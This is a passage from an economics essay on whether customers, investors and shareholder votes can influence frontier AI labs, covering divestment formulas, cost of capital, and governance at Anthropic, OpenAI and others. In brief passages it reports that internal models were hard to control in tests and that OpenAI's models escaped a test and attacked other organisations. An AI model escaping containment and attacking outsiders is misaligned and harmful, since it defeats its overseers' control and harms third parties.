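Customers with specialized needs may have to go elsewhere. Peterson contrasts two companies that worked with OpenAI. Ginkgo, a biotechnology company, had GPT-5 propose experiments, which its automated laboratory then carried out. The partners reported that this cut the cost of producing one protein by 40 percent. A general model suited Ginkgo because the laboratory could use its suggestions unmodified. The robot maker Figure needed models designed for its robots, found that this work didn't fit OpenAI's broader aims, and chose to develop its own. An individual subscriber has little chance of getting the research they want from OpenAI if a business partner like Figure could not.

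Labs can still adapt a model after the main training, for example by training it further on tutoring. Customers have more influence at this stage because the work is cheaper and labs can do it separately for each market.

### Where customers do shape research

Coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, are probably the clearest case of customers steering research. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026, according to the company's funding announcements. Its share of Anthropic's revenue rose from about 10 percent to 18 percent. Businesses pay by use for much of this work, so a lab can quickly see whether a better agent earns more.

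This is close to what Acemoglu's theory predicts. There are many programmers, their time is expensive, and companies will pay a lot for a tool that saves some of it. Labs also find coding unusually easy to train for, because a computer can run a program and check whether it works. Brockman's memo is also consistent with the theory, because in it he asks staff to improve the abilities that people would pay to use.

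But the labs had their own reasons to want good coding agents. OpenAI has made an automated AI researcher a goal, and Anthropic uses its models to write a substantial part of its own code. Customers were paying for something the labs already wanted to build, so the success of coding agents doesn't show whether customers could have moved the labs towards something the labs did not want. That success may also have sped up AI development, because a tool that helps a bank's programmers can also help a lab's.

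Cybersecurity could turn out similarly. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that OpenAI's president wants the company to do more in that market. Businesses want help finding flaws in their software before criminals do, but a model that is good at finding flaws can also help criminals.

Demand might also pull research away from workplace uses and toward entertainment. In *AI as Entertainment*, Kommers and Holtzman (2026) argue that companies' plans for earning back their investment will influence future AI more than anything else, and they expect much of the money to come from entertainment. They cite a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 73 percent had used AI companions, most often for entertainment. A lab that depended on this market would have less reason to stop a model from making things up, since that can be an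 advantage in a story. Kommers and Holtzman's argument fits Peterson's calculation, since both give expected revenue more weight than current sales. It is still a forecast, and in 2026 business customers seemed to matter more to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Labs that can do without AI customers

Some companies can pay for frontier models with money from their other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, took in about $350 billion in 2024, of which roughly $265 billion came from advertising. Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising that year, nearly all of its revenue. A boycott of Google's Gemini that cost Alphabet $1 billion a year would take away about 0.3 percent of its 2024 revenue. Meta let anyone download its Llama models for free, so unhappy users had no subscription to cancel.

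To put financial pressure on Google's AI work, people would have to stop using Search and YouTube in large enough numbers for advertisers to notice. Companies that fund their AI work through advertising still care about AI sales, because they hope to make money from their models eventually and their shareholders can object if the spending gets too high.

A lab can also use a model without selling it. On November 24, 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models had been hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest models, and staff were debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said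 that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

An internal model can pay for itself without being sold if it helps the lab build the next model, for example by writing code, running experiments and finding cheaper ways to train. Customers can't refuse to buy a model that isn't for sale, and they may not know it exists. Their choices about the lab's public models affect the internal model only indirectly, through the money and confidence they give the lab.

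Using a model internally costs a company revenue, because the chips running it can't serve customers. According to figures Peterson uses, OpenAI had more than $20 billion in annualized revenue in 2025 and about 1.9 gigawatts of computing, or roughly $10.5 billion per gigawatt. If it could sell all the computing it had, moving half a gigawatt from customers to research would cost it about $5 billion a year in revenue. This estimate relies on an average across all 1.9 gigawatts, some of which already went to research.

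Strong customer demand gives a lab a reason to do less with its models internally. When customers leave, the lab gives up less revenue by assigning the spare chips to researchers, so a boycott meant to slow AI development could speed up a lab's research for a while.

### When a rival takes more risk

Competition for customers also affects how carefully labs test their models, because each month of delay risks losing subscribers to a rival's newer model. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Straits Times, describes how two employees warned OpenAI's executives about security during tests. The executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Months later, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and attacked other organisations. OpenAI set the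 deadline itself, and the article doesn't establish that customers were asking for the models by a certain date.

The labs' published safety policies, which are revised often, openly address competitive pressure. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the level of risk in the world has changed, and judge that relaxing its own rules would not add meaningfully to the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

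Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* once committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, though a footnote allowed weaker safeguards if a rival was already creating a serious risk. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause alone. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. According to *Time*, Anthropic still promised to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant.

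The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own use of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This gave Google DeepMind more freedom than OpenAI's policy gives OpenAI, because that policy lists conditions that OpenAI must meet before it relaxes its safeguards.

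All three companies have a point, because a lab that stops alone may lose its customers to a less careful one without making anybody much safer. But if each lab's safeguards depend on what the others do, a single reckless release can weaken several policies at once. These clauses would not require other labs to become more careful if millions of customers moved to the most careful one, although lost revenue might persuade them to.

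OpenAI's promise to make an announcement whenever it relaxes a safeguard is the most useful of these provisions to customers. They would know which safeguard the company had weakened and which rival it blamed, and could object to that decision, as critics did to the wording of the Pentagon contract.

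## Withholding capital from AI companies

A frontier lab pays for chips and research years before customers pay it back, and investors cover much of the difference. People who object to what a lab is doing can sell its shares, decline to buy new ones, or ask their pension fund to do either. If enough of them do, building should become more expensive for the lab.

### From refusal to a cancelled project

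Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled a stock market in which some investors will not own polluting companies. The other investors then have to hold all of the polluters' shares. A portfolio with too much of one industry is risky, so they take the extra shares only at a lower price. A lower price gives the buyer a higher expected return, so the company's cost of capital rises.

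Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year. If they require a return of 10 percent, they will pay $100 for it. If they already own more of the company than they would like and require 11 percent, they will pay about $99.10. To satisfy its owners, the company now needs an expected return of 11 percent on new projects, so it drops a data centre that it expects to return 10.5 percent.

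A polluter can also pay to clean up and win back the investors it lost, which makes sense once its low share price costs it more than reform would. According to *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, no polluter would reform unless green investors made up more than 20 percent of the market. At the time, they held at most 10 percent of invested funds.

Selling existing shares affects a company only indirectly, because it received its money when it first issued them. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, point out that the seller hands any votes to a buyer who probably cares less about the harm. Refusing to buy newly issued shares is more direct, since that money would have gone to the company. But Berk and van Binsbergen expect plenty of other investors to step in whenever a project looks profitable, which is the same kind of leakage that occurs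 with customers.

### The size of the effect

Berk and van Binsbergen derive an approximate formula for how much refusal raises the targeted companies' cost of capital, compared with that of other companies:

rise in cost of capital ≈ MRP × V × [γ / (1 − γ)] × (1 − ρ²)

- MRP is the market risk premium, the extra yearly return that investors expect from shares over safe assets. Berk and van Binsbergen use 6 percent.
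- V is the targeted companies' share of the stock market's total value.
- γ is the share of investors' wealth that belongs to people who refuse. Dividing it by 1 − γ compares their money with the money of everyone left to hold the shares.
- ρ is the correlation between the returns on targeted shares and on other shares. If it is close to one, the two are near-perfect substitutes, and investors need very little inducement to swap one for the other.

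For the United States, they treat companies outside an ethical share index as the targets. These make up 27 percent of the market, their correlation with the rest is 0.93, and about 2 percent of investors' money refuses to hold them. The formula gives

6% × 0.27 × (0.02 / 0.98) × (1 − 0.93²) ≈ 0.0045%,

or a little under half a basis point. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point. Even if a third of all money refused, as the most generous industry estimates of ethical investing suggest, the rise would be only about 11 basis points. For scale, ten basis points on a $10 billion data centre come to $10 million a year.

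The formula needs an adjustment for an AI company. Berk and van Binsbergen left out a term, the variance of the targeted shares divided by that of the market, because in their data the two were about equal. A newly listed AI company's shares probably swing more. Suppose Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion in a market worth $75 trillion, so that V is 2 percent. Suppose also that its shares are twice as volatile as the market, which makes their variance four times as large, and that ρ is 0.6. The valuation is real, and the other figures are assumptions. The rise in Anthropic's cost of capital is then

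6% × 0.02 × 4 × (1 − 0.6²) × γ / (1 − γ) ≈ 0.31% × γ / (1 − γ).

| Share of investors' wealth that refuses | Rise in cost of capital | Extra yearly cost of a $10 billion data centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.6 basis points | $0.6 million |
| 10% | 3 basis points | $3 million |
| 25% | 10 basis points | $10 million |
| 50% | 31 basis points | $31 million |
| 75% | 92 basis points | $92 million |

To raise Anthropic's cost of capital by 0.1 percentage points, investors holding a quarter of all the money in the market would have to refuse to fund it. If the company had required a 15 percent return from its projects, it would now require 15.1 percent, and would cancel only the projects it expected to return between 15 and 15.1 percent.

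A lab's share price would change more than its list of projects, because most of its value comes from cash that investors expect more than ten years from now. In Peterson's main case, described in the previous section, ten extra basis points would reduce Anthropic's value by about 1.4 percent. Selling the same number of new shares in November 2026 would then have raised roughly $1.3 billion less.

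Withholding capital from the whole AI industry would have more effect than withholding it from one lab. If AI companies made up 30 percent of the market, with average volatility and a correlation of 0.8 with the rest of the market, refusal by a quarter of investors would raise the companies' cost of capital by about 22 basis points. But those investors would have to give up holding most of the largest technology companies.

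### What share and bond prices show

Berk and van Binsbergen also looked for the effect in actual share prices. When a company joined the ethical index, its share price rose by about a quarter of one percent, too little to distinguish from chance.

Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*, get nearly the same result, half a basis point, when they put these assumptions into their own model. They warn against concluding that divestment never works, because the effect rises to 24 basis points if investors with half the wealth divest. They also report estimates, based on share prices and expected profits, that greener American companies had a cost of capital 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points lower than polluting ones. The evidence from bonds is weaker. Some studies find that companies pay 3 to 8 basis points less on green bonds, and others find no difference.

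A gap of 2.5 points is far too large to result from a few investors withholding capital. Some of it may come from people who buy green shares as insurance, expecting them to do well if climate change gets worse. Similarly, someone who fears losing their job to AI has a financial reason to own AI shares, which would probably do well if that happened. Public worry about AI could therefore make capital cheaper for AI labs.

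Many ethical investors also seem to care little about how much their choice achieves. In one experiment that Pastor and colleagues describe, experienced investors were willing to pay more for a sustainable investment, but they would pay no more for one that cut ten times as much carbon as another. A person may reasonably refuse to profit from something they think is wrong, even if the refusal changes nothing. But a campaign to slow a lab down needs supporters who will choose the tactic that works best.

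Berk and van Binsbergen suggest funding worthwhile projects that ordinary investors would turn down. Suppose a company that tests AI models for dangerous abilities can offer investors only a 5 percent return when they want 10. An investor who accepts 5 percent makes possible a company that nobody else would have funded, whereas refusing to fund a profitable data centre only leaves it to another investor.

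### When expensive capital makes a company worse

Making it more expensive for a harmful company to raise money can also lead it to do more harm. In *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, Hartzmark and Shue (2024) explain that a higher cost of capital makes quick returns more attractive, and that cleaner production often takes longer to pay off.

A hypothetical manufacturer has $100 million to spend. Its old, dirty process would return $113 million after one year, and a cleaner plant would return $135 million after three. At an 8 percent cost of capital, those returns are worth $104.6 million and $107.2 million today, so the manufacturer builds the cleaner plant. At 12 percent, they are worth $100.9 million and $96.1 million, so it keeps the dirty process.

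Hartzmark and Shue sorted companies into five groups by their greenhouse gas emissions per unit of output. The average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the average company in the cleanest. When capital became more expensive, dirty companies polluted more, while clean companies' emissions hardly changed. The Evidence-Based Investor puts the effect at 6.2 more tonnes of emissions per million dollars of sales for each percentage-point increase in a dirty company's cost of capital.

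One of their examples is Martin Marietta, which supplies building materials and has spent money on cleaner ways of making cement. If it went back to its 2016 methods, its emissions would rise by about a million tons a year, 30 times the total emissions of the insurer Travelers. Moving money from Martin Marietta to Travelers could therefore raise emissions considerably, and Travelers has almost none left to cut.

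Hartzmark and Shue mostly studied events other than divestment that changed companies' financing costs, such as industry downturns, so they have to assume that companies would react to divestment in the same way. They do not claim that divestment does harm overall, since it could also give companies a reason to reform. However, they found that sustainable funds had offered dirty companies little reward for reforming.

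Part of this applies to AI labs. Safety testing delays revenue, and research on controlling future models may not be useful for years. A lab short of cash could cut both, or accept a customer it would otherwise turn away. Brockman gave his instruction to plan over a shorter period while OpenAI was struggling to raise money. Hartzmark and Shue's theory predicts this kind of change, although Brockman also had a future stock market listing in mind.

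The theory fits less well for a lab's largest projects. A new data centre or a much more powerful model costs a great deal now and pays off slowly, like the cleaner plant, so a high cost of capital would make a lab postpone these projects first. Expensive capital could therefore make labs both slower and less careful. Someone who mainly wants AI development to slow down might accept that, but someone who wants more thorough testing probably should not. Testing the theory directly would be difficult, because the risk from an AI model has no unit like a tonne of carbon.

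When Anthropic went public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related argument for raising money. He said that a stronger financial position "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Amodei had an interest in saying so, and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if safety decisions hurt profits, the share price would fall and investors would have reason to pressure the company.

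### Who supplies the money

Anthropic's fundraising shows how quickly the sums have grown and who provides them. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists the company's earlier private rounds, and The Decoder's *Claude company Anthropic nears a trillion dollar valuation* describes the May 2026 round. Anthropic (2026) reported the proceeds of its public offering in November.

| Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead investors or main buyers |
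|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC and Coatue |
| May 2026 | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia |
| November 2026 | $117.6 billion | about $1.5 trillion | Public investors and seven technology companies |

Most of the lead investors are private firms that invest for wealthy clients and institutions, but GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign funds, manages public money. Singaporeans therefore have a stake in Anthropic that they did not individually choose and cannot sell.

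In November, ordinary investors could buy Anthropic's shares for the first time. The offering, priced at $83 a share, raised $93.5 billion. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of this, and existing shareholders who sold received the rest. Anthropic sold another $26.0 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC Partners. These privately sold shares carry no general voting rights.

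Some of that private money had already been promised. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's purchase of about $10 billion reduced its remaining financing commitment from $20 billion to $10 billion. AMD's $2.5 billion likewise counted towards an earlier commitment of up to $5 billion. Anthropic got the money sooner and no longer had to meet conditions for it.

The offering also protects Anthropic from anyone who refuses to invest now. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of the year. The two November sales added about $117 billion after fees. Zinner puts Anthropic's total spending commitments at roughly $900 billion, more than Reuters had reported earlier, but only $70.7 billion of that falls due in the 12 months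 after September 30. Anthropic could pay that three times over without selling another share. A campaign to withhold capital would have had more effect before November, and would now have more effect on OpenAI, which still needs to raise money.

### Investors who are also suppliers

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake after the offering at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent. Google had invested about $33 billion and Amazon about $18 billion. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity.

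A supplier can afford to pay more for a lab's shares than other investors can. Suppose a chip company buys $10 billion of new shares, the lab spends all of that on the company's chips, and the company makes 40 cents of profit on each dollar of sales. It gets $4 billion back, so the shares cost it a net $6 billion. If the shares turn out to be worth $7 billion, the chip company gains $1 billion, while an ordinary investor who paid the same price would lose $3 billion. This advantage disappears if the lab would have bought the chips anyway. Where the advantage exists, other investors' refusal to buy shares has less effect, because the supplier will pay a price that they would not.

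Suppliers also have gains on earlier investments to protect. Lichtenberg estimates that Amazon and Google together had a paper profit of about $260 billion on Anthropic at the offering price. If either refused to invest more and other investors lost confidence, it could lose more on the shares it already owned than it saved.

The same companies would be very powerful if they did refuse, because they could withhold chips and computing as well as money. Sales through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft also made up about 44 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these three were simultaneously its investors, customers, distributors and competitors, and that the resulting conflicts were "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate".

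The number of investors who must refuse therefore depends on who they are. Millions of small shareholders might add a few basis points to Anthropic's financing costs by refusing, while two or three suppliers could force it to change its plans. Large private investors fall in between, because few firms can put a billion dollars into a single company. OpenAI ran into this limit when it had to lower its fundraising target in late 2026.

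### Savers in index funds

Many people own shares through index funds, which buy every company on a published list in proportion to its market value. If the list includes an AI lab, the fund buys it automatically, and a saver who objects has to leave the fund. Ethical index funds exist, but Berk and van Binsbergen report that they held just over $200 billion, less than 2 percent of the about $12 trillion then held by index funds in general.

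Index funds reduce the number of people who refuse to invest in an AI company, but they can make each refusal lower its share price more. An index fund keeps the same fraction of a company at any price, so it doesn't buy what others sell. Suppose refusers hold 10 percent of investors' wealth and index funds hold 30 percent. The remaining 60 percent must then own 70 percent of the company's shares, a sixth more than usual. Without index funds, the other 90 percent would have to own only a ninth more than usual, and the price would fall less. But many of the people campaigners hope to recruit have their savings in index funds.

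### Lenders and the fear of losing money

AI companies also borrow, and lenders have more reason to be cautious than shareholders do. If a lab succeeds, its lenders get only the agreed interest, however much its shares rise, so lenders care mostly about whether the company will be able to repay.

Suppose a lender wants to earn 4 percent on average and expects to recover half the loan if the borrower defaults. If the chance of default within the year is 2 percent, the lender must charge 5.1 percent interest. If the chance is 10 percent, it must charge 10 percent. On a $10 billion loan, the increase costs the borrower about $490 million a year. Under the assumptions used earlier, if a quarter of all investors refused on moral grounds to invest, Anthropic would pay about $10 million more on the same sum. Doubts about repayment could therefore restrain building far more than moral disapproval.

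Guarantees can weaken this discipline. In one deal, a separate company bought Google's AI chips with borrowed money and leased them to Anthropic. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* says the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone arranged the debt, which it puts at roughly $36 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts it at about $35 billion, of which the chip company Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The lenders of that $29 billion need to check whether Broadcom can pay, but have much less reason to check whether Anthropic's plans make sense. An interviewee in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* described a similar arrangement in which Nvidia backs debt for OpenAI's data centres and OpenAI buys Nvidia's chips.

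The Bank of England warned about such financing in late November 2026. In *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, Reuters reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one place more likely to spread. It added that share prices still looked high by some measures and depended on AI delivering the expected profits. The Bank was concerned about losses in the financial system, so a dangerous model that reliably earned money would not have troubled it on those grounds.

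Shareholders seem to apply much the same test. Anthropic told them in its prospectus that advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if companies developed it irresponsibly, and they still bought $93.5 billion of shares. They did argue about the price, and the valuation of about $1.5 trillion was below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Mowshowitz thought the October filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. This suggests that Anthropic expected investors to worry more about the cost of caution than about the risk of too little caution.

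Lenders and shareholders will fund almost any pace of building while profits look certain. If they come to doubt those profits, they can slow building sharply, but they will first slow the companies that most need outside money, which also have the strongest reason to release a model early or skip a test. A credit squeeze in late 2026 would probably have hurt OpenAI before Anthropic, which had enough cash for several years, or Google, which had advertising income, regardless of which company was most careful.

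## Shareholder votes and who controls the companies

An investor who sells a lab's shares gives up the votes that come with them. In *Exit versus Voice*, Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) argue that those votes can do more good than selling, which barely changes a company's cost of capital. In their model, shareholders who care only slightly about other people still vote for the policy that is best for everyone.

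### Why a little altruism can be enough

Suppose a lab worth $1.5 trillion could spend $1 billion on a safeguard that would prevent $3 billion of harm to outsiders. A person with $500 of the lab's shares owns one three-billionth of the company, so the safeguard would cost that person about 33 cents. Everyone else together would gain about $2 billion, after subtracting what the other shareholders pay. A mostly selfish person might well give up 33 cents for that.

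In general, a shareholder votes for the safeguard if

λ × [h − (1 − s) × d] > s × d.

Here d is the cost of the safeguard, h is the harm it prevents and s is the fraction of the company the shareholder owns. The weight λ, between zero and one, is how much the shareholder cares about a dollar of other people's welfare compared with a dollar of their own. The left side is the net benefit to everyone else, multiplied by λ, and the right side is the shareholder's loss.

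In the example, the shareholder votes yes if λ is above about one six-billionth. As s gets smaller, the shareholder's own loss approaches zero, and anyone with a λ above zero votes yes whenever h is greater than d. A planner who cared equally about everyone would follow the same rule. But someone who owned the whole lab would lose the full $1 billion, and would pay for the safeguard only if their λ were above one third.

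Broccardo and colleagues apply this to the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 was deciding whether to burn the toxic chemical PFOA or release it into the Ohio River. Burning it would have cost $19 million, and releasing it did an estimated $350 million of harm. The Bronfman family owned about a fifth of DuPont, so its share of the cost would have been $3.8 million, and it would have favoured burning only if its λ was above about 0.01. Burning would have cost an investor with $500,000 spread across the whole American stock market 19 cents. The example is hypothetical, since there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision. But it suggests that a large shareholder, whom economists usually value for monitoring managers, may be the wrong person to decide about harm to outsiders.

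Voting also stops shareholders from leaving the cost to others, as they could if the lab asked for donations. The result binds the losing side too, much like a tax, so every shareholder bears their 33 cents of the cost.

Selling shares requires much more altruism, because the seller gives up a good investment and leakage undoes part of the effect. In the model, using the same example, nobody would divest unless some investors cared about strangers at least a quarter as much as about themselves.

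### What the model assumes

Broccardo and colleagues assume that the vote binds the company and that small shareholders with at least some concern for others hold most of the votes. If the majority have no such concern, voting achieves nothing, and selling shares or boycotting the company works better.

They also assume that everybody knows h and d. Shareholders in an AI lab could estimate the harm from a new model at anything from zero to the end of civilisation. The lab's managers know more about the model, but their jobs and the value of their shares depend on it.

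Shareholders must also weigh a safeguard's cost against the harm it prevents. Someone who counts only the harm would vote to spend $5 billion to prevent $3 billion of damage. People who vote on many companies at once may make the opposite mistake of counting only the cost. If a thousand companies each adopted a safeguard that cost a saver 33 cents, the total would be about $330, and a saver who needed the money might start voting against them.

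Somebody also has to pay to put a proposal to a vote, and a small shareholder has little reason to. A fund could pay and charge its savers a fee. Broccardo and colleagues calculate that if a proposal at DuPont had cost $1 million, savers would have joined such a fund only if their λ was above 0.003. That threshold is still low, but it is far higher than the one for voting.

A takeover can reverse even a successful vote. Suppose a safeguard lowers a lab's share price from $100 to $90. A selfish buyer offers $95 a share and warns that anyone who refuses will get only $92 if the bid succeeds. No small shareholder can stop the bid alone, so each does better by accepting. The buyer then removes the safeguard and gains $5 a share. Hart and Zingales call this process "amoral drift". American courts now let a board block most bids that a majority of shareholders opposes, which makes the drift less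 likely.

### Owners of the whole market

An entirely selfish investor may also want to restrain a company if they own shares in all the others. If a lab's careless release helps criminals shut down banks and airlines, an index fund that holds shares in all of these companies loses money on the banks and airlines.

Suppose a lab can save $1 billion by skipping a security test, but skipping it would cost other listed companies an expected total of $3 billion. An investor who owns one millionth of every company would gain $1,000 and lose $3,000, and so should vote for the test. An investor who owns several rival labs has another reason to favor restraint, because they gain nothing when a rushed release moves customers from one of their labs to another.

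Broccardo and colleagues accept this argument but leave it out of their model because they also want to study harm to people who own no shares, which the argument does not cover. If skipping the test cost other companies only $500 million but cost the public $20 billion, the same investor would gain $1,000 and lose $500, so a selfish investor would vote to skip it.

A portfolio leaves out most of what people value, including their health, their friends and, for most workers, their future wages. An AI system that replaced millions of employees might raise profits across the whole market. Diversified shareholders would then gain as investors even if many of them lost their jobs.

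The gap is widest for catastrophic risks. If all listed shares are worth $75 trillion, as assumed earlier, a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction costs their owners $75 billion on average. A decision that raised the value of a $1.5 trillion lab by more than 5 percent would offset that loss. The same chance amounts to about eight million expected deaths, which enter the calculation only as lost profits.

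### Anthropic's founders and its trust

The frontier labs mostly do not meet the model's conditions, because small outside shareholders rarely have a majority of the votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists five classes of shares. The public can buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the only Class F share, which has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters and no right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes Anthropic's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

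The founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each. Lichtenberg reports that 846.8 million shares are about 5 percent of the company, so the seven founders together own roughly 10 percent. They could give away 98 percent of their shares and still control the Class F vote. Amazon and Google own far more than any founder, but they hold Class N shares, which generally have no votes.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust limits the founders' power. It has up to five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, and it holds the only Class T share. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors, while the founders' votes decide the other three. In October 2026 the trust had one empty seat, and its trustees included Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national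 security think tank.

The founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said this could help preserve the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Employees hold a separate class of shares that lets them vote on only a few matters, but Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trustees.

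Outside shareholders can rarely enforce the trust's rules. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) reports that to sue over the trust agreement, they must hold at least 10 percent of the eligible votes for a year and throughout the lawsuit. If about two thirds of Anthropic's shares can vote, that much stock would cost roughly $100 billion at the offering price. Ordinary investors therefore have to rely on the trustees, the company and the founders, who can also enforce the agreement.

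Public shareholders could decide a vote if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the Class F share, because its votes would then split in the same proportions as the public's.

In the earlier example, each founder would bear about 1.4 percent of the safeguard's $1 billion cost, or $14 million. A founder would vote for it only if their λ were above about 0.007, close to the figure for the Bronfmans. But each founder has promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, which would reduce the personal cost to under $3 million. The pledge makes a founder's incentives a little more like a small shareholder's, though founders also have their reputations and life's work at stake.

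### OpenAI's foundation

*OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) reported that OpenAI, still privately owned, might go public in 2027. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the OpenAI Foundation held 26 percent of the company when it reorganised in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent.

The foundation, a nonprofit, appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time. This power comes from a special class of shares, not from its 26 percent stake. The California Attorney General (2025) recorded in an agreement with OpenAI that the foundation keeps this power as long as it holds those shares. Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed OpenAI's original reorganisation plan, points out that only the foundation can appoint directors, but others may also be able to remove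 them.

Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that OpenAI also accepted an unusual rule that its directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders" when they decide on safety and security. A committee of the foundation can stop a release even if the AI model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. In *Exit versus Voice*, a voter weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm. OpenAI's directors must leave shareholders' losses out of that comparison, which should make them more cautious than the planner in the paper's model.

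In practice, the two boards have nearly the same members. Someone who sits on both has to protect the mission as a foundation director and also help run a business that is trying to raise tens of billions of dollars. The exceptions include Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, whom the foundation appointed in September 2026. Both sit only on the foundation's board, and they can attend the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

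At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives make most decisions about releases. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether a model is safe enough to release, although the safety committee can intervene. At Anthropic, according to Sharma, the chief executive and another senior official make the final judgement on risk. The board and the trust must approve their judgement only when the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already create the risk.

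### The listed technology companies

Shares with extra votes are common among American technology companies. Fortune (2026) reports that founders typically get 10 or even 20 votes a share, and that companies defend this by saying it lets founders plan for the long term. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41 percent of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

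If a founder owns a fraction x of a company, all of it in ten-vote shares, and everybody else has one vote a share, the founder's share of the votes is

10x / (1 + 9x).

If a founder's shares carry ten votes each and all other shares carry one, the founder needs only about 9 percent of the company to have half the votes. Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13 percent of Meta in 2025, which would give him 60 percent of the votes under this ratio, and he actually had about 61 percent. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together had just over half the votes. Alphabet also has a class of shares with no votes.

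Elon Musk has more control over SpaceX, which bought his AI company xAI in February 2026. He owned about 42 percent of SpaceX, according to Fortune, and Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) put his share of the votes at 85.1 percent before the company's stock market offering. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), holders of the shares that carry ten votes each can elect a majority of the board by themselves. Only they can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman, and he holds most of those shares.

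Microsoft comes closest to the company in *Exit versus Voice*. Microsoft has a single class of shares, with one vote per share, and no founder or family has a large stake.

| Company | Who has most control | Share of general votes | Who chooses the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Seven co-founders and a trust | 50.1% through the founders' Class F share | The trust chooses four of seven directors, and shareholders, led by the founders, choose three |
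| OpenAI (October 2025) | OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the equity | Control comes from special governance rights | The foundation |
| Alphabet (2025) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over 50% | All voting shareholders, so in effect the two founders |
| Meta (2025) | Mark Zuckerberg | About 61% | All voting shareholders, so in effect Zuckerberg |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI (before its 2026 offering) | Elon Musk | 85.1% | Ten-vote shares choose a majority, and all shareholders choose the rest, so in effect Musk |
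| Microsoft (2025) | No single shareholder | The largest holders, Vanguard and BlackRock, have less than 10% each | All shareholders |

Broccardo and colleagues foresaw that founders who expect future shareholders to vote for costly safeguards can protect themselves by giving the public weaker voting rights from the start. The model therefore works best at companies whose founders did not expect such votes or left long ago.

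### Shareholder resolutions

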